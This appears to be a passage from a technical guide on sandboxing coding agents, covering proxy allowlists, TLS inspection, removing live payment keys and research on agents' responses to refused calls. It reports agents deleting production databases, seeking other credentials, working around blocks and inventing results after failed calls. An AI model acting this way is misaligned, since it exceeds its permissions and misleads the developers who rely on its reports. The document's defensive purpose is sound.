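In the `npm ci` example, the proxy can detect that npm contacted the registry, but not which package npm requested. GitHub's workflow firewall works this way by default. It reads the host name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an HTTPS connection and doesn't decrypt the rest.

TLS inspection lets the proxy read the rest of the request. The team creates its own certificate authority, which can issue certificates for any website, and makes programs in the sandbox trust it. When npm tries to reach the registry, the proxy answers with a certificate it has made for `registry.npmjs.org`. npm accepts the certificate and sends its request, which the proxy decrypts to check the path and the method (such as GET for reading or POST for sending data). If the rules allow the request, the proxy forwards it to the registry over a second encrypted connection.

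Filtering by path can be useful with git, because downloading and pushing code both use `github.com` and a rule for the host can't separate them. In NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the proxy allows the paths that `git clone` and `git fetch` use and refuses the path for `git push`. A rule about methods alone would not work here, because git sends a POST request when it fetches code over HTTPS. For example, Codex's cloud version can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are normally for reading, but that would also block git downloads over HTTPS.

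Docker's rules can also limit a host to particular methods and paths. A plain rule that allows a host permits every path and method on it, and adding a narrower allow rule doesn't change that. A developer who wants the agent only to read from an API should therefore use the narrower rule alone. A rule that denies one path, however, overrides a broader rule that allows it. When a decision depends on the path, Docker blocks any connection it can't inspect.

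OpenShell also checks which program is calling, and allows a connection only if the same block of the policy lists both the program and the destination. In the default policy, described in preview documentation from March 2026, Claude Code and GitHub's `gh` tool have read-only access to GitHub's API. But the block for installing Python packages also lets Python reach `api.github.com` without inspection, so a Python script with a suitable GitHub token could make changes there. The proxy can identify Python but not the script it is running, which makes this kind of rule weakest for the languages that agents use most.

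Inspection takes work to set up because programs keep their lists of trusted certificates in different places. According to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its coding model in large numbers of sandboxes and had to install its certificate authority in the system's list and in separate lists for particular language runtimes. It also had to configure common package managers. Programs that accept only one particular certificate for their service, a practice called pinning, stop working under inspection. The March version of Docker Sandboxes let a developer exempt the host such a program connects to. The proxy then still checked the host's name and port but passed the traffic through unread.

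The proxy can also leak secrets. An inspecting proxy can read the shop's key in the header of a request to the payment service. OpenShell's default policy decrypts connections to `api.anthropic.com`, so the proxy can read the agent's whole conversation with the model. Anyone who obtains the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any HTTPS site to a program that trusts that authority. GitHub's firewall creates a new authority for each session, limits it to one day and deletes the key afterwards, but a sudden shutdown can leave the key behind.

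GitHub's guide to this feature, *SSL Bump*, lists running AI agents as an inappropriate use of inspection, although one of its own examples runs Copilot. Most of the risks it lists concern the private key, which the firewall stores on the same machine as the agent's container. Keeping the proxy and its key on a separate machine would reduce those risks, but the proxy could still read all the traffic passing through it. The shop's agent needs only a few hosts, none of which needs a path rule, so the developers can do without inspection.

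### A policy for the web shop

During the agent phase, the shop's proxy has to allow the model's service and the payment company's documentation. The test database runs inside the sandbox, so tests can use it without going through the proxy. Here is a first attempt at the policy for Docker Sandboxes:

```sh
sbx policy init deny-all
sbx policy allow network "api.anthropic.com:443"
sbx policy allow network "*.payments.example:443"
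sbx policy deny network "api.payments.example"
sbx policy deny network "10.0.4.12:5432"
```

The wildcard covers the payment company's documentation, which is spread over several subdomains. Although the policy denies everything by default, Docker asks the developer to approve any destination that no rule covers, unless an organisation manages the policy centrally. An approval stays in force until somebody removes it. The two deny rules block the live payment service and the production database without a prompt, so nobody can open either one by approving a request in a hurry.

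`sbx policy check network`, followed by a destination, reports whether the current rules would allow it. The developers try six requests:

| Request | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness calls `api.anthropic.com:443` | Exact name | Allowed |
| The fetch tool reads `docs.payments.example:443` | Wildcard | Allowed |
| A test sends a refund to `api.payments.example:443` | Deny rule, which overrides the wildcard | Refused |
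| The agent runs `npm install`, which calls `registry.npmjs.org:443` | None | Not allowed unless a developer approves it |
| A test connects to PostgreSQL at `10.0.4.12:5432` | Deny rule for the address and port | Refused |
| A script opens `dashboard.payments.example:443` | Wildcard | Allowed by mistake |

The wildcard allows the last request because the developers denied the payment company's API but forgot its dashboard, where anyone who is logged in can issue refunds. They could add another deny rule for the dashboard, but the wildcard would still allow any subdomain the company creates later. It is safer to replace the wildcard with the exact names of the documentation sites. The deny rule for the API can stay in case somebody adds the wildcard again.

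Docker's add-on packages, called kits, can include their own rules, and so can the built-in kits for particular agents, so developers should run `sbx policy ls` to see every rule that applies. The check command only evaluates the rules, so it can't show whether some traffic bypasses the proxy.

### Audit mode, policy changes and mirrors

A new policy usually blocks a host the team needs but forgot to list. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built has an audit mode, which lets every request through and logs those the policy would have refused. The log helps a team complete its list, but calls to a forgotten production address also go through. The shop should use audit mode only where a live call could do no harm, such as on a spare machine with no production credentials and no connection to the company network.

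Enforcing the policy and reading the log of blocked requests is safer. GitHub's workflow logs group these requests by host and list suggested presets to add, such as `node` after a blocked call to npm's registry. A developer should still check whether the agent needs that host, because accepting every suggestion will allow whatever the agent has tried to reach.

Zarov and colleagues' proxy answers a blocked request with a 403 error that gives the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. GitHub's architecture guide also describes a 403 error for a blocked host, but a demonstration in GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* ends with a connection timeout. A developer who sees a timeout should therefore check the firewall's logs before assuming that a service is down.

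The shop needs a second, looser policy for setup. A proxy that sees only host names checks a connection only when it opens, so a package's install script could open one during setup and keep using it after the switch to the stricter policy. Zarov and colleagues' proxy prevents this by closing every connection made under the old policy. The command that changes the policy finishes only once the new one is in force, and the agent runs its first command after that. The shop avoids the problem by starting a new container for each phase.

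A team whose agents often need new packages can run a registry mirror, which is an internal copy of a public registry. Reflection's proxy can send package requests to mirrors or fixed snapshots, so the package manager works normally and most downloads stay inside the company, though some requests still reach the public registries. Reflection controlled this traffic partly because large numbers of agents could overload other people's services. Each request carries its sandbox's identity, so the shared logs record which sandbox made it.

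A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand still lets the agent trigger requests to the outside registry. The shop's rule would allow only a fixed snapshot during the agent phase, which would sometimes give the agent an older version of a package. Two developers probably don't need to maintain a snapshot when they can run setup again for the occasional new package.

Registries can also contain code that an agent shouldn't see. In some of Zarov and colleagues' tasks in the Go programming language, the public registry offered later versions of the code the agent was supposed to fix, and these included the solution, as did copies under other owners' names. The researchers had to deny the paths for the project and its copies before allowing the rest of the registry. A company that publishes its own packages has a related risk, because the registry that supplies its dependencies may also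 accept new releases. Allowing only downloads would prevent an agent from publishing a broken version to customers, but that requires a rule on paths or methods.

### What a host rule can't see

Many services put all their customers under one hostname. A rule that allows `github.com` allows strangers' repositories as well as the shop's, and Docker warns that agents could use broad hosts like this to send data out. Inspecting the URL path helps when the path includes the account name. For example, GitHub's firewall can allow `https://github.com/myorg/*` and block other organisations' code.

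Cloud storage services often put the account name in the host name. Docker's "Balanced" preset allows `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which covers every customer's files on Azure's storage service, possibly including the shop's own production backups. Listing one storage account's exact host name is much safer, provided the team knows which account it needs.

Even filtering by path may not separate test payments from live ones. When test and live mode share a host, a test refund and a real one may differ only in their API key, and Docker's rules don't match on keys.

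A host rule also doesn't limit what the agent sends. If the proxy allows a documentation site, a command can send customer data to that site. Restricting the agent to GET requests doesn't prevent this, because the data can be part of the web address. An inspecting proxy could search requests for card numbers or email addresses, but it would miss data in a format it isn't set up to recognize. Vendors document ways to get around a check that relies on the host name alone.

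The policy also has to allow connections to the model's provider, which receives whatever the agent's commands print. The proxy can't block this traffic without stopping the agent, so the team has to keep customer data out of the environment.

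## Keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach

A rule about hosts can't separate test refunds from real ones at Stripe, a large payment company. According to Stripe's *API Reference*, both go to `api.stripe.com`, and the key in the request determines the mode. Suppose the shop's payment company works the same way. This command requests a refund:

```sh
curl https://api.payments.example/v1/refunds \
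  -u "$PAYMENT_KEY:" -d charge=ch_1
```

The same refund request moves no money when `PAYMENT_KEY` starts with `sk_test_`, but gives a customer a real refund when the key starts with `sk_live_`.

The provider may offer some protection against accidents. Stripe's *API keys* explains that test mode and live mode can't use each other's records, so a live key can't refund a test charge. A refund test that ran with the live key and an invented charge number would therefore fail harmlessly. But if somebody filled the test database from the real orders table, it contains real charge numbers, and a test run with the live key would refund real customers.

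### Finding and replacing live keys

The developers start by searching for live keys, outside any agent session. These commands report where keys are without printing them:

```sh
grep -rl '[rs]k_live_' . ~/.config
git log --all --oneline -G'[rs]k_live_'
env | grep -c '[rs]k_live_'
```

`grep -rl` lists files that contain a live key, `git log` lists commits that added or removed one, and the last line counts matches among the terminal's environment variables. If a key is in an old commit, the developers have to revoke it, because the agent can read the project's history. Database passwords have no standard prefix, so the developers also search for the production addresses listed in their inventory.

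A search of files will miss some logins. Stripe's command-line tool, for example, now keeps its login in the operating system's credential store, according to Stripe's *login*. If the developer approved live mode when logging in, an agent can switch to it with `stripe switch --live` without seeing a key. `stripe login list` shows which accounts the tool can use, and `stripe logout` ends the session. Older versions saved the login in `~/.config/stripe/config.toml`, and Stripe warned that uninstalling the tool leaves this file behind.

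The developers then put a test key in every settings file on their laptops and keep the live key only on the live server. The agent's everyday tests use test doubles, so they don't even need the test key. If the payment library requires a key, any made-up string works. The setup script can also stop if it finds `_live_` in the project's settings.

### Narrowing the keys that remain

The live server, the weekly contract test and the release job still need credentials. Each should have its own, limited to one environment and as few actions as possible. The PocketOS token allowed far more than its owner needed.

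Stripe's *Restricted API keys* shows how to create a narrower key. For each kind of record, such as customers or disputes, the developer chooses no access, read access or write access. The shop's developers can create a test key with no permissions, run the contract test, and add the permissions named in the error messages until the test passes. They then repeat this for the live shop's functions and create a live key with the same permissions.

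These permissions are still fairly coarse. Write access covers both creating and deleting, and a key that can refund one order can presumably refund all of them.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it allows | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment test key | Weekly contract test | Pretend charges and refunds | Every three months |
| Payment live key | Live server | Real charges and refunds | Every three months, or when a developer leaves |
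| Database password for the shop | Live server | Reading and changing rows, but not dropping tables | Every three months, or when a developer leaves |
| Database password for migrations | Release job | Changing tables | One hour after the release starts |

Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from forgotten copies. PostgreSQL can set an expiry time for a password, so a migration password left in a log can be useless by the next day. When a developer replaces a Stripe key, the old one can keep working for up to seven days while the servers switch over. This overlap is useful for a routine change, but after a leak the developer should expire the old key immediately.

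### Blocking reads of everything else

A developer's home folder often holds other credentials, such as cloud logins in `~/.aws` and private keys in `~/.ssh`. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, and Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block. A developer can list folders under `denyRead`, but this only stops shell commands from reading them. Claude Code's own Read tool needs a separate permission rule. This is an example of the split between tools and commands described in the University of Vermont guide.

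A list also protects only the places somebody thought of, and at PocketOS the token was in an unrelated file. Blocking the whole home folder and allowing exceptions is safer. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a protected environment for coding agents that does this on Linux. It puts an empty folder in place of the home folder, then adds back the compilers and a copy of the project. On macOS, the environment relies on a list of known credential locations instead. Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting keeps sandboxed commands out of most of the home folder.

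The shop's container makes this easy because the developers share only the project folder with it, and Docker doesn't pass the laptop's environment variables into a container unless told to. Developers who run Claude Code without a container can set `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which strips credentials from the environment of every process Claude Code starts, including processes outside the sandbox.

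The harness's own login to the model usually has to stay in the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent built on the Agents API can read the key in its environment, so OpenAI provides a key that can only connect an environment.

### Adding the key outside the sandbox

Suppose the developers make an exception to their rule so that the agent can read bug reports at `bugs.example`, which requires a token. If they put the token in an environment variable, any command can print it, and the output then goes to the model's provider. Credential injection keeps the token out of the sandbox:

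1. A developer stores the token with a proxy outside the sandbox and names the host it is for.
2. A command in the sandbox sends a request to `bugs.example`. In place of the token, the request has a placeholder or nothing at all.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the host and adds the real token.
4. The bug tracker accepts the request, and the command receives the answer.

The placeholder lets programs start if they require a token. Docker's *Credentials* gives `proxy-managed` as an example of a placeholder value.

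Claude Code's cloud sessions have a version of this called network secrets, where the proxy adds the secret to any request for the matching host. According to Anthropic, setting up a secret also lets the agent reach that host, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block it. Every session in that environment can use the secret until someone deletes it, no matter who started the session. By contrast, anyone who uses the environment can read its ordinary environment variables, so a key doesn't belong there.

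GitHub requests go through a separate proxy that holds the real GitHub token. This proxy limits API requests to the repositories attached to the session and blocks branch deletions, but it doesn't restrict which branches the agent can push to. In the shop, a push to the main branch updates the live site, so the developers also need GitHub's branch protection.

On a developer's machine, Claude Code can replace a credential with a placeholder in the same way, but this requires an experimental setting for decrypting traffic. The developer should specify which hosts may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy will substitute the real value in requests to every host on the allowlist, which might include a documentation site that doesn't need it. The method is of little use for the shop's orders database, because PostgreSQL drivers generally don't use the proxy.

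Matching on the host alone is often too loose. Zhao gives the example of an agent with a token for one company's code on GitHub. The same host lets users publish text, so the agent could use the proxy to post the company's private code publicly. Aegis OS therefore ties each secret to a host, a method and the start of a path. It simplifies the path first, so that `../..` can't hide an address's real destination, and it searches the outgoing text for keys.

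Zhao ran 80 attacks of eight kinds, including misuse of an allowed host. All succeeded on an unprotected machine, and none did under Aegis OS. Switching off any one component let the kind of attack it was meant to block succeed again, which is good evidence that each component contributes to the protection. But Zhao chose both the attacks and the defences, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks Zhao didn't anticipate.

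Injection can also make a payment host more dangerous. Documentation from Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, uses `api.stripe.com` as an example of a host whose requests have a key added. If a test was missing its double and called the payment company without a key, the call would normally fail, but if the shop injected its live key, the call could issue a real refund.

A proxy might replace a test key with the live one. According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, the cloud proxy sets the key on every request to the chosen host, even requests without the placeholder. Docker's custom secrets for local sandboxes do require the placeholder.

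If the proxy holds only the test key, the same behaviour keeps a live key left in an old file from reaching the payment company during the supervised integration test, because the proxy would overwrite it. The developers can check this by sending a request with a nonsense key. If the request succeeds, the proxy replaced the key.

### Removing secrets after setup

If only the setup phase needs a secret, removing it afterward is better than hiding it, because the agent can then neither read the secret nor use it. In Codex's cloud version, the setup script can use secrets such as the token for a private package registry, and OpenAI removes them before the model issues its first command.

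This works only for values that the developer enters as secrets. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task, so a production password entered as one stays available to the agent. The setup script can also save a copy of a secret that remains after the original is removed. For example, it might write the registry token to `.npmrc`, npm's settings file, or to `~/.bashrc`, which OpenAI suggests for variables that need to last beyond setup.

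Codex may then save the container, including any file the setup script wrote a secret to, and reuse it for up to 12 hours. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares these saved containers. The setup script should therefore delete any such file, and a developer can check by searching for the secret's name in a new session.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can also receive secrets and variables, but GitHub describes variables that stay available to the scripts and tools the agent runs. A developer who moves a project from Codex to Copilot shouldn't assume that a value will disappear after setup.

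### What an agent can do with a key it can't see

If a proxy authenticates an agent's requests with a key, the agent can do whatever the key allows, even if it can't read the key. Hiding the AWS credentials this way would not have saved Grigorev's course platform. He had asked the agent to delete some resources, and the proxy would have authenticated the requests from `terraform destroy` like any others. (AWS requests are signed, but Claude Code's proxy can re-sign them with the real key.) A credential that could delete servers but not databases would have prevented the worst of the loss.

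Hiding credentials helps more when nobody meant to give the agent access, as with the PocketOS token. It would not have helped on the Supabase site, where the developer had connected the agent to the live database on purpose.

Some experienced engineers conclude that hiding keys isn't worth much trouble. Gold (2026), in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, describes giving agents access to SSH keys, an email password and production machines. Commands fetch the secrets by name from a vault as they run, so the values usually stay out of the model's prompt, but the agents can still read them directly if they need to. According to OpenAI's guidance, too, a secret that moves from a vault into the agent's environment is exposed to the agent's code.

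Gold's main reason is speed, since an agent with production access can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. He compares granting this access to giving an inexperienced colleague the access the job requires, even though the colleague might fall for a phishing email. He also thinks the newest models are much harder to trick with prompt injection.

Gold gives agents this much access only when he is using frontier models and working on code he trusts. He calls opening a random GitHub project with the same access a "very bad idea". He runs the agents in containers, partly to limit mistakes, but doesn't expect the containers to stop a hijacked agent.

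As Gold points out, hiding a key doesn't remove the biggest risk, because an agent with full control of a production server can erase the server without ever seeing the SSH key that let it in. This is a reason to limit what the agent can do on the server, but it doesn't justify giving the agent the key.

Gold's confidence in newer models is also mostly about their resistance to prompt injection. Better resistance would not have stopped the agents that deleted the course platform and the PocketOS database, because they made mistakes without anyone tricking them. Gold acknowledges that agents still make mistakes, but his containers can't protect a production machine that the agent is allowed to log in to.

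The comparison with a colleague works better for repairing an outage than for writing code. Somebody has to access production during an outage, and a slow repair can be costly, but the shop's coding agent doesn't need that access. If the developers want an agent's help with an outage, they can start a separate session with read-only access to the logs and deploy the fix themselves. Gold's method is faster, and the extra speed may be worth the risk for one expert running a personal service. The risk is harder to justify when customers would bear part of the loss.

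### Safeguards on the service's side

A production service can refuse some requests even when they carry a valid key. This safeguard matters most when the other measures have failed, because it doesn't depend on how the developers set up the agent's machine.

A production service can refuse calls from development networks. Stripe lets a developer attach an access policy to a key so that it works only from chosen IP addresses, and the shop can limit its live key to the live server's address. If an agent finds a copy of the key and uses it on a laptop, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the shop, which also learns that a copy was left within the agent's reach. The block fails if the laptop shares the server's public address, as it might if both connect through the same company gateway.

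For companies whose servers change addresses, Stripe can allow a provider's entire network, such as Amazon's, but that rule would also admit a coding agent running on Amazon's cloud. Deleting a policy is risky too, because the keys it covered then work from any address. The shop can similarly restrict its own database server, which should accept connections only from the live server and the release job.

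Another option is to require a confirmation that the agent can't supply. A flag such as `--force` doesn't provide this, because the agent can add it to the command. Prisma 8's `db update` is better designed, since it lists each change that would destroy data and refuses to continue without approval. But according to Madden, the `-y` flag accepts the listed changes, and an agent can type that too.

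Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a stronger check for agents whose job includes payments. The developer marks a restricted key as belonging to an agent. When the agent requests a refund with that key, Stripe returns the error `approval_required` and asks a designated reviewer to approve it. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund. Otherwise no money moves, and the request expires after 14 days. Default rules cover refunds, payouts and several other actions. The developer can add conditions, such as a minimum amount, or block an action outright.

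This doesn't protect the shop if the agent finds an ordinary key, because Stripe's default rules apply only to keys marked for agents. It also fails if the agent controls a browser in which the reviewer is logged in, since the agent could then approve its own request. A reviewer who gets dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them, as Claude Code users often do with its prompts. Requiring approval only above a minimum amount can help, because the reviewer then sees only the refunds that deserve attention. The shop's coding agent has no reason to issue real refunds, so it is simpler to give it no live key.

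Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the PocketOS loss much easier to reverse. But a delay on deleting the disk doesn't help if a command empties the tables instead, as Prisma did on the Supabase site.

Backups cover both cases, provided the same credential can't delete them. At PocketOS and on the course platform, the automatic backups disappeared along with the database, at least as far as the owner could tell. The shop should keep a daily copy in a separate account. The job that makes the copy should be able to add files but not delete or overwrite them, and a developer should occasionally restore a copy to make sure it works. With daily copies, the shop can still lose up to a day of orders. Prisma's planned migration service would reduce this loss by making a backup right before each change.

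Finally, a tool can leave out the dangerous command, as Prisma 8 does with its old reset command, so an agent can't talk a developer into approving it. If a delete query doesn't specify which rows to remove, it would empty the whole table, and optional checks in Prisma 8 can reject it. Neither protection works if an agent uses the production password to connect to the database without Prisma.

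## How agents perform and behave when calls are refused

With the network rule in force and the live keys removed from the laptops, an agent that tries to reach production gets an error. What the agent does next affects how much of its task it completes, what the work costs and how far a developer can trust the result.

### What restrictions cost in Boundary-Bench

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much security restrictions reduce coding agents' performance. They used Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds such restrictions to an existing test, in this case the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In these tasks, an agent works on the command line to do things like compile a program or set up a web server. They tested twelve models, each in a fixed harness. Anthropic's four ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's three in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other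 four in Terminus-2.

Each pair of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had root access and full internet access. The middle level removed root access but left the network and files open. The strictest level also made most of the disk read-only, removed further privileges and forced all traffic through a proxy. The proxy allowed 205 domains, mostly code hosts, cloud services and package registries, plus the harness's connection to its model. A firewall rule on the agent's user account rejected any traffic that didn't go through the proxy. The researchers didn't add hosts for particular tasks or tell the agents about the restrictions.

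From the open level to the strictest, every pair's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost. With no restrictions, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol each cost about $46 for one run through all the tasks. At the strictest level, both still solved about three quarters of the tasks, but Sol cost $59 and Grok cost $123. Grok's drop in success also depended on the harness, and was 13.9 points instead of 7.1 when it ran in Codex. A team that chooses an agent by its unrestricted score may pick the wrong one for a restricted environment.

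Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level. Six required writing to a read-only part of the disk, and one needed a file from a blocked site. The table shows how runs ended on the other 82 tasks, averaged over the twelve pairs. A run counts as an early stop if it failed and was among the shortest tenth of runs for its task.

| Outcome | Open | No root access | Strictest |
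|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 7.4 points in total, 5.6 of them before the network rule applied. The last step changed the network, files and privileges together, so the remaining 1.8 points can't be attributed to the network alone. This is fairly good news for the shop, whose rule is mainly about the network. Its proxy is outside the agent's container, so the agent can keep root access inside the container and install what it needs, though this weakens protection against hostile code.

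The study also used only one benchmark, whose tasks involve more compiling and installing than most work on a web shop. Its three attempts per task are too few to rank models with close scores. It measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but not whether the restrictions would stop an attack or a mistaken deletion.

### What agents do after a refusal

Among runs with complete logs, about a third of those at the strictest level met at least one refusal. Runs that met a network refusal had 10.5 on average. The researchers estimate that 62% of network refusals came from repeat attempts at an address that was already blocked. One run retried the same address 86 times. Package installers often retry automatically, so the model didn't initiate all of these attempts.

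The proxy returned a bare "403 Forbidden", which doesn't show whether the cause is a missing login, a fault on the remote server or a deliberate rule. Agents never retried after errors that sound final, such as "Read-only file system".

When repeating a request doesn't work, agents look for another way. One task needed a package for the statistics language R, and its main download sites returned 403 in 31 of 36 runs. The agents tried other sites until they found the package in an operating-system repository that the proxy allowed.

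The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex to run each of two tasks 100 times at the open level and 100 times at the strictest. The median cost of both tasks roughly tripled at the strictest level. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. After reading all 200 restricted runs, the researchers attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

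This persistence helps an agent get past a missing package, but it is a risk when the obstacle is there to protect production. If an agent in the shop can't reach the payment service, it might look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

Some agents invent a result when a call is refused. One task asked for the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in a dataset, which required a file from a blocked site. Thirteen runs passed by submitting the number the benchmark expected. In the run the paper describes in detail, the download failed and the agent submitted the number without counting any tokens. The benchmark checked only for the number, which the model may have memorised in training.

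*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models that could act only by calling the tools of a simulated service. The agents gave up in at least 89% of trials when the error message reported only that a permission was missing or a rate limit had been reached. They had no terminal in which to build a workaround, which probably explains much of the difference from Boundary-Bench. The messages also named the cause, unlike a bare 403.

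### What a refusal should say

The error from the Avalon-M1 proxy includes a reason for the refusal, unlike the bare 403 in Boundary-Bench. Zarov and colleagues didn't measure whether the reason changed what agents did next, but other experiments suggest it can.

In Xu and Wu's rate-limit tests, a refused call would succeed if repeated. Agents completed 59% of the tasks when the error message was "Operation failed." but only 5% when it mentioned the rate limit, because most of them then stopped. Stopping was a mistake in these tests, but it is the right response to a block that is meant to last.

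Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested a coding agent on six tasks in which it had to get data from a service that refused access, write the data to a file and check the file with tests. With the ordinary error, the two models made 7.7 and 3.8 requests on average, and wrote a made-up results file in 33% and 50% of runs. The researchers then added a note after the error, explaining that retrying or changing the request would not help and that the agent should tell the user. In all 12 runs with the note, the agent made one request, reported the problem and wrote no results file. The test was small and used small open models, and the note changed both the wording and its position in the conversation, so either could have made the difference.

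A refusal message should also name an action the agent can take. Agents recovered in 6% of trials when Xu and Wu's rate-limit message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it named the call to repeat. Advice that the agent can't follow may be worse than none. After a login expired, adding a terminal command to the message cut recovery from 82% to 45%, because the agents had no terminal and many stopped without trying the login tool they did have. For the shop, the message could suggest the payment double that is already in the project. As with the test runner's guard, the message shouldn't explain how to lift the block.

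In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) recommends telling the agent which person or rule refused the call and that the action was not performed. The second detail matters for payments because, after a timeout, an agent can't tell whether a refund went through, and trying again could pay the customer twice. Joshi also suggests forbidding workarounds when the rule is firm, but leaves open whether models will still try the same action in another form.

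The refusal should arrive as an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, then made the tool fail. With a typical set of instructions, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. A proxy that returns an ordinary web page with the word "blocked" on it could cause the same problem. An error status isn't always enough. Woo and colleagues' agent still invented files after receiving one, perhaps because it had to produce a file, whereas Sethi and colleagues' model only had to answer a question.

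For a blocked refund, the shop could use this message:

```
403: The shop's network rule blocks api.payments.example.
The request was not sent. Do not retry it or look for another route.
Use the payment double in test/doubles instead.
If the task needs the real service, say so in your final report
and finish the rest.
```

The agent may never receive the full refusal message, because the shop's proxy refuses a connection before encryption starts and many programs then show only the status code. For example, `curl` prints "CONNECT tunnel failed, response 403" and leaves out the explanation. An inspecting proxy, like Zarov and colleagues', can return the reason as an ordinary response. The shop can put the message in its test runner's guard, which raises its own error before the request reaches the proxy. Woo and colleagues point out that Claude Code also lets a hook add text after a failed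 tool call.

### Telling the agent the rule beforehand

The shop should also put the rule in its project instructions, because some models barely change their behavior after a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers had been removed from a search index, and had the search tool refuse instead of returning irrelevant pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "unknown" 50% of the time after a bare refusal, 57% after an explanation and 81% when the message also suggested another search or answering "unknown". For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, an explanation from the tool raised the share of "unknown" answers only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A sentence in their standing instructions, with no refusal from the tool, raised it to 17.3%.

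The comparison with blocked network calls is loose, since Sonnet and Opus could often give the right answer from memory. But adding the rule to the instructions takes almost no effort, and the agent then doesn't need to discover it through errors.

The instructions also need to cover what the agent should do when a call fails. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that treats refusals as a normal part of the work. In one mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another, it suggests a way to work without the blocked resource or asks how to proceed. The second mode suits the shop better, because most tasks can continue with a double. The developers can tell the agent to use the double, finish what it can and list anything it couldn't check. They should also tell it never to invent a service's response, and should treat any result that depends on a blocked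 call as suspect.

### Sorting the tasks before the run

A team can predict where most of the trouble will be by running known solutions under the restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues did this with Terminal-Bench's own solutions at the strictest level, before looking at the agents' results. Fifty solutions worked unchanged, and the researchers had to write new solutions that complied for another 32 tasks. On the 50 tasks, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the cost averaged 1.14 times the unrestricted cost. On the 32 tasks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost averaged 2.59 times the unrestricted cost.

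The benchmark's solutions used outside hosts in 36 of the 89 tasks, and most of those hosts were not on the allowed list. But the network rule alone ruled out only one task, because the allowed hosts offered equivalents for everything else. For example, the main R site was blocked, but the same packages were available from the conda-forge registry. An agent that knows about these equivalents at the start doesn't have to search for them.

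The shop's new tasks don't come with solutions to test, but the developers can run the build and the existing tests under the agent-phase rule, then read each task for anything the container lacks. Most tasks will fall into one of these groups:

- "Fix the rounding of partial refunds" needs only the code, the doubles and the test database, so the agent can start at once.
- "Add a PDF receipt" needs a new package, which a developer can install during setup. A larger team might supply it through a registry mirror.
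- "Find out why Friday's live refunds failed" needs production data, so a developer should do it or give the agent a cleaned extract of the logs.

The developers can also set `fetch-retries=0` in npm's settings for the agent phase, so that npm doesn't retry a download the proxy will keep refusing.

The checks on the finished work need the same attention. In five tasks, Terminal-Bench's checks could reject a valid solution because they looked for a tool only in places where an agent without root access couldn't install it. Correcting the check for one of these tasks, a database program, raised the success rate from 0% to 80.6%. In the shop, a check that waits for a real receipt email would similarly fail correct code.

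### A budget for 100 tasks

This example budget uses invented tasks. Suppose the shop has a batch of 100 tasks, and without restrictions the agent would need $0.50 and 20 minutes for each. The developers sort them and find that 60 will work under the rule, 35 need something the container lacks, and 5 need production. They do those 5 themselves and leave the other 95 to the agent.

Boundary-Bench's averages give a rough estimate for the rest. The 60 straightforward tasks cost 1.14 times as much as before and take the same time. The 35 harder ones cost 2.59 times as much and take 36% longer. The 36% is the increase for successful runs on such tasks. The estimate of tasks solved uses each group's success rate. The last row assumes the developers supply what 25 of the harder tasks lack, and those tasks then match the straightforward ones.

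| Plan for the 95 tasks | Model cost | Agent time | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | $47.50 | 32 hours | 69 |
| Restrictions, nothing prepared | $79.53 | 36 hours | 62 |
| Restrictions, 25 tasks prepared | $61.40 | 33 hours | 66 |

Preparation saves about $18 and gets four more tasks done. The $18 wouldn't pay for much developer time if each of the 25 tasks needed its own fix, but one good test double for the payment service might serve most of them. The table probably overstates the extra cost of a rule that covers only the network, because Boundary-Bench also restricted files and privileges. It may understate the time, since a failed run can continue until it reaches its limit.

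Each task therefore needs its own limits. In this example, a harder task costs about $1.30 on average, so a cap of $3 and one hour allows a slow run to succeed. If all 95 tasks reached the cap, the bill would be $285, so the developers also set a limit of $120 for the batch. Keeping the old limits would waste money on runs stopped before they could succeed, because restricted agents often need longer to reach a correct solution.

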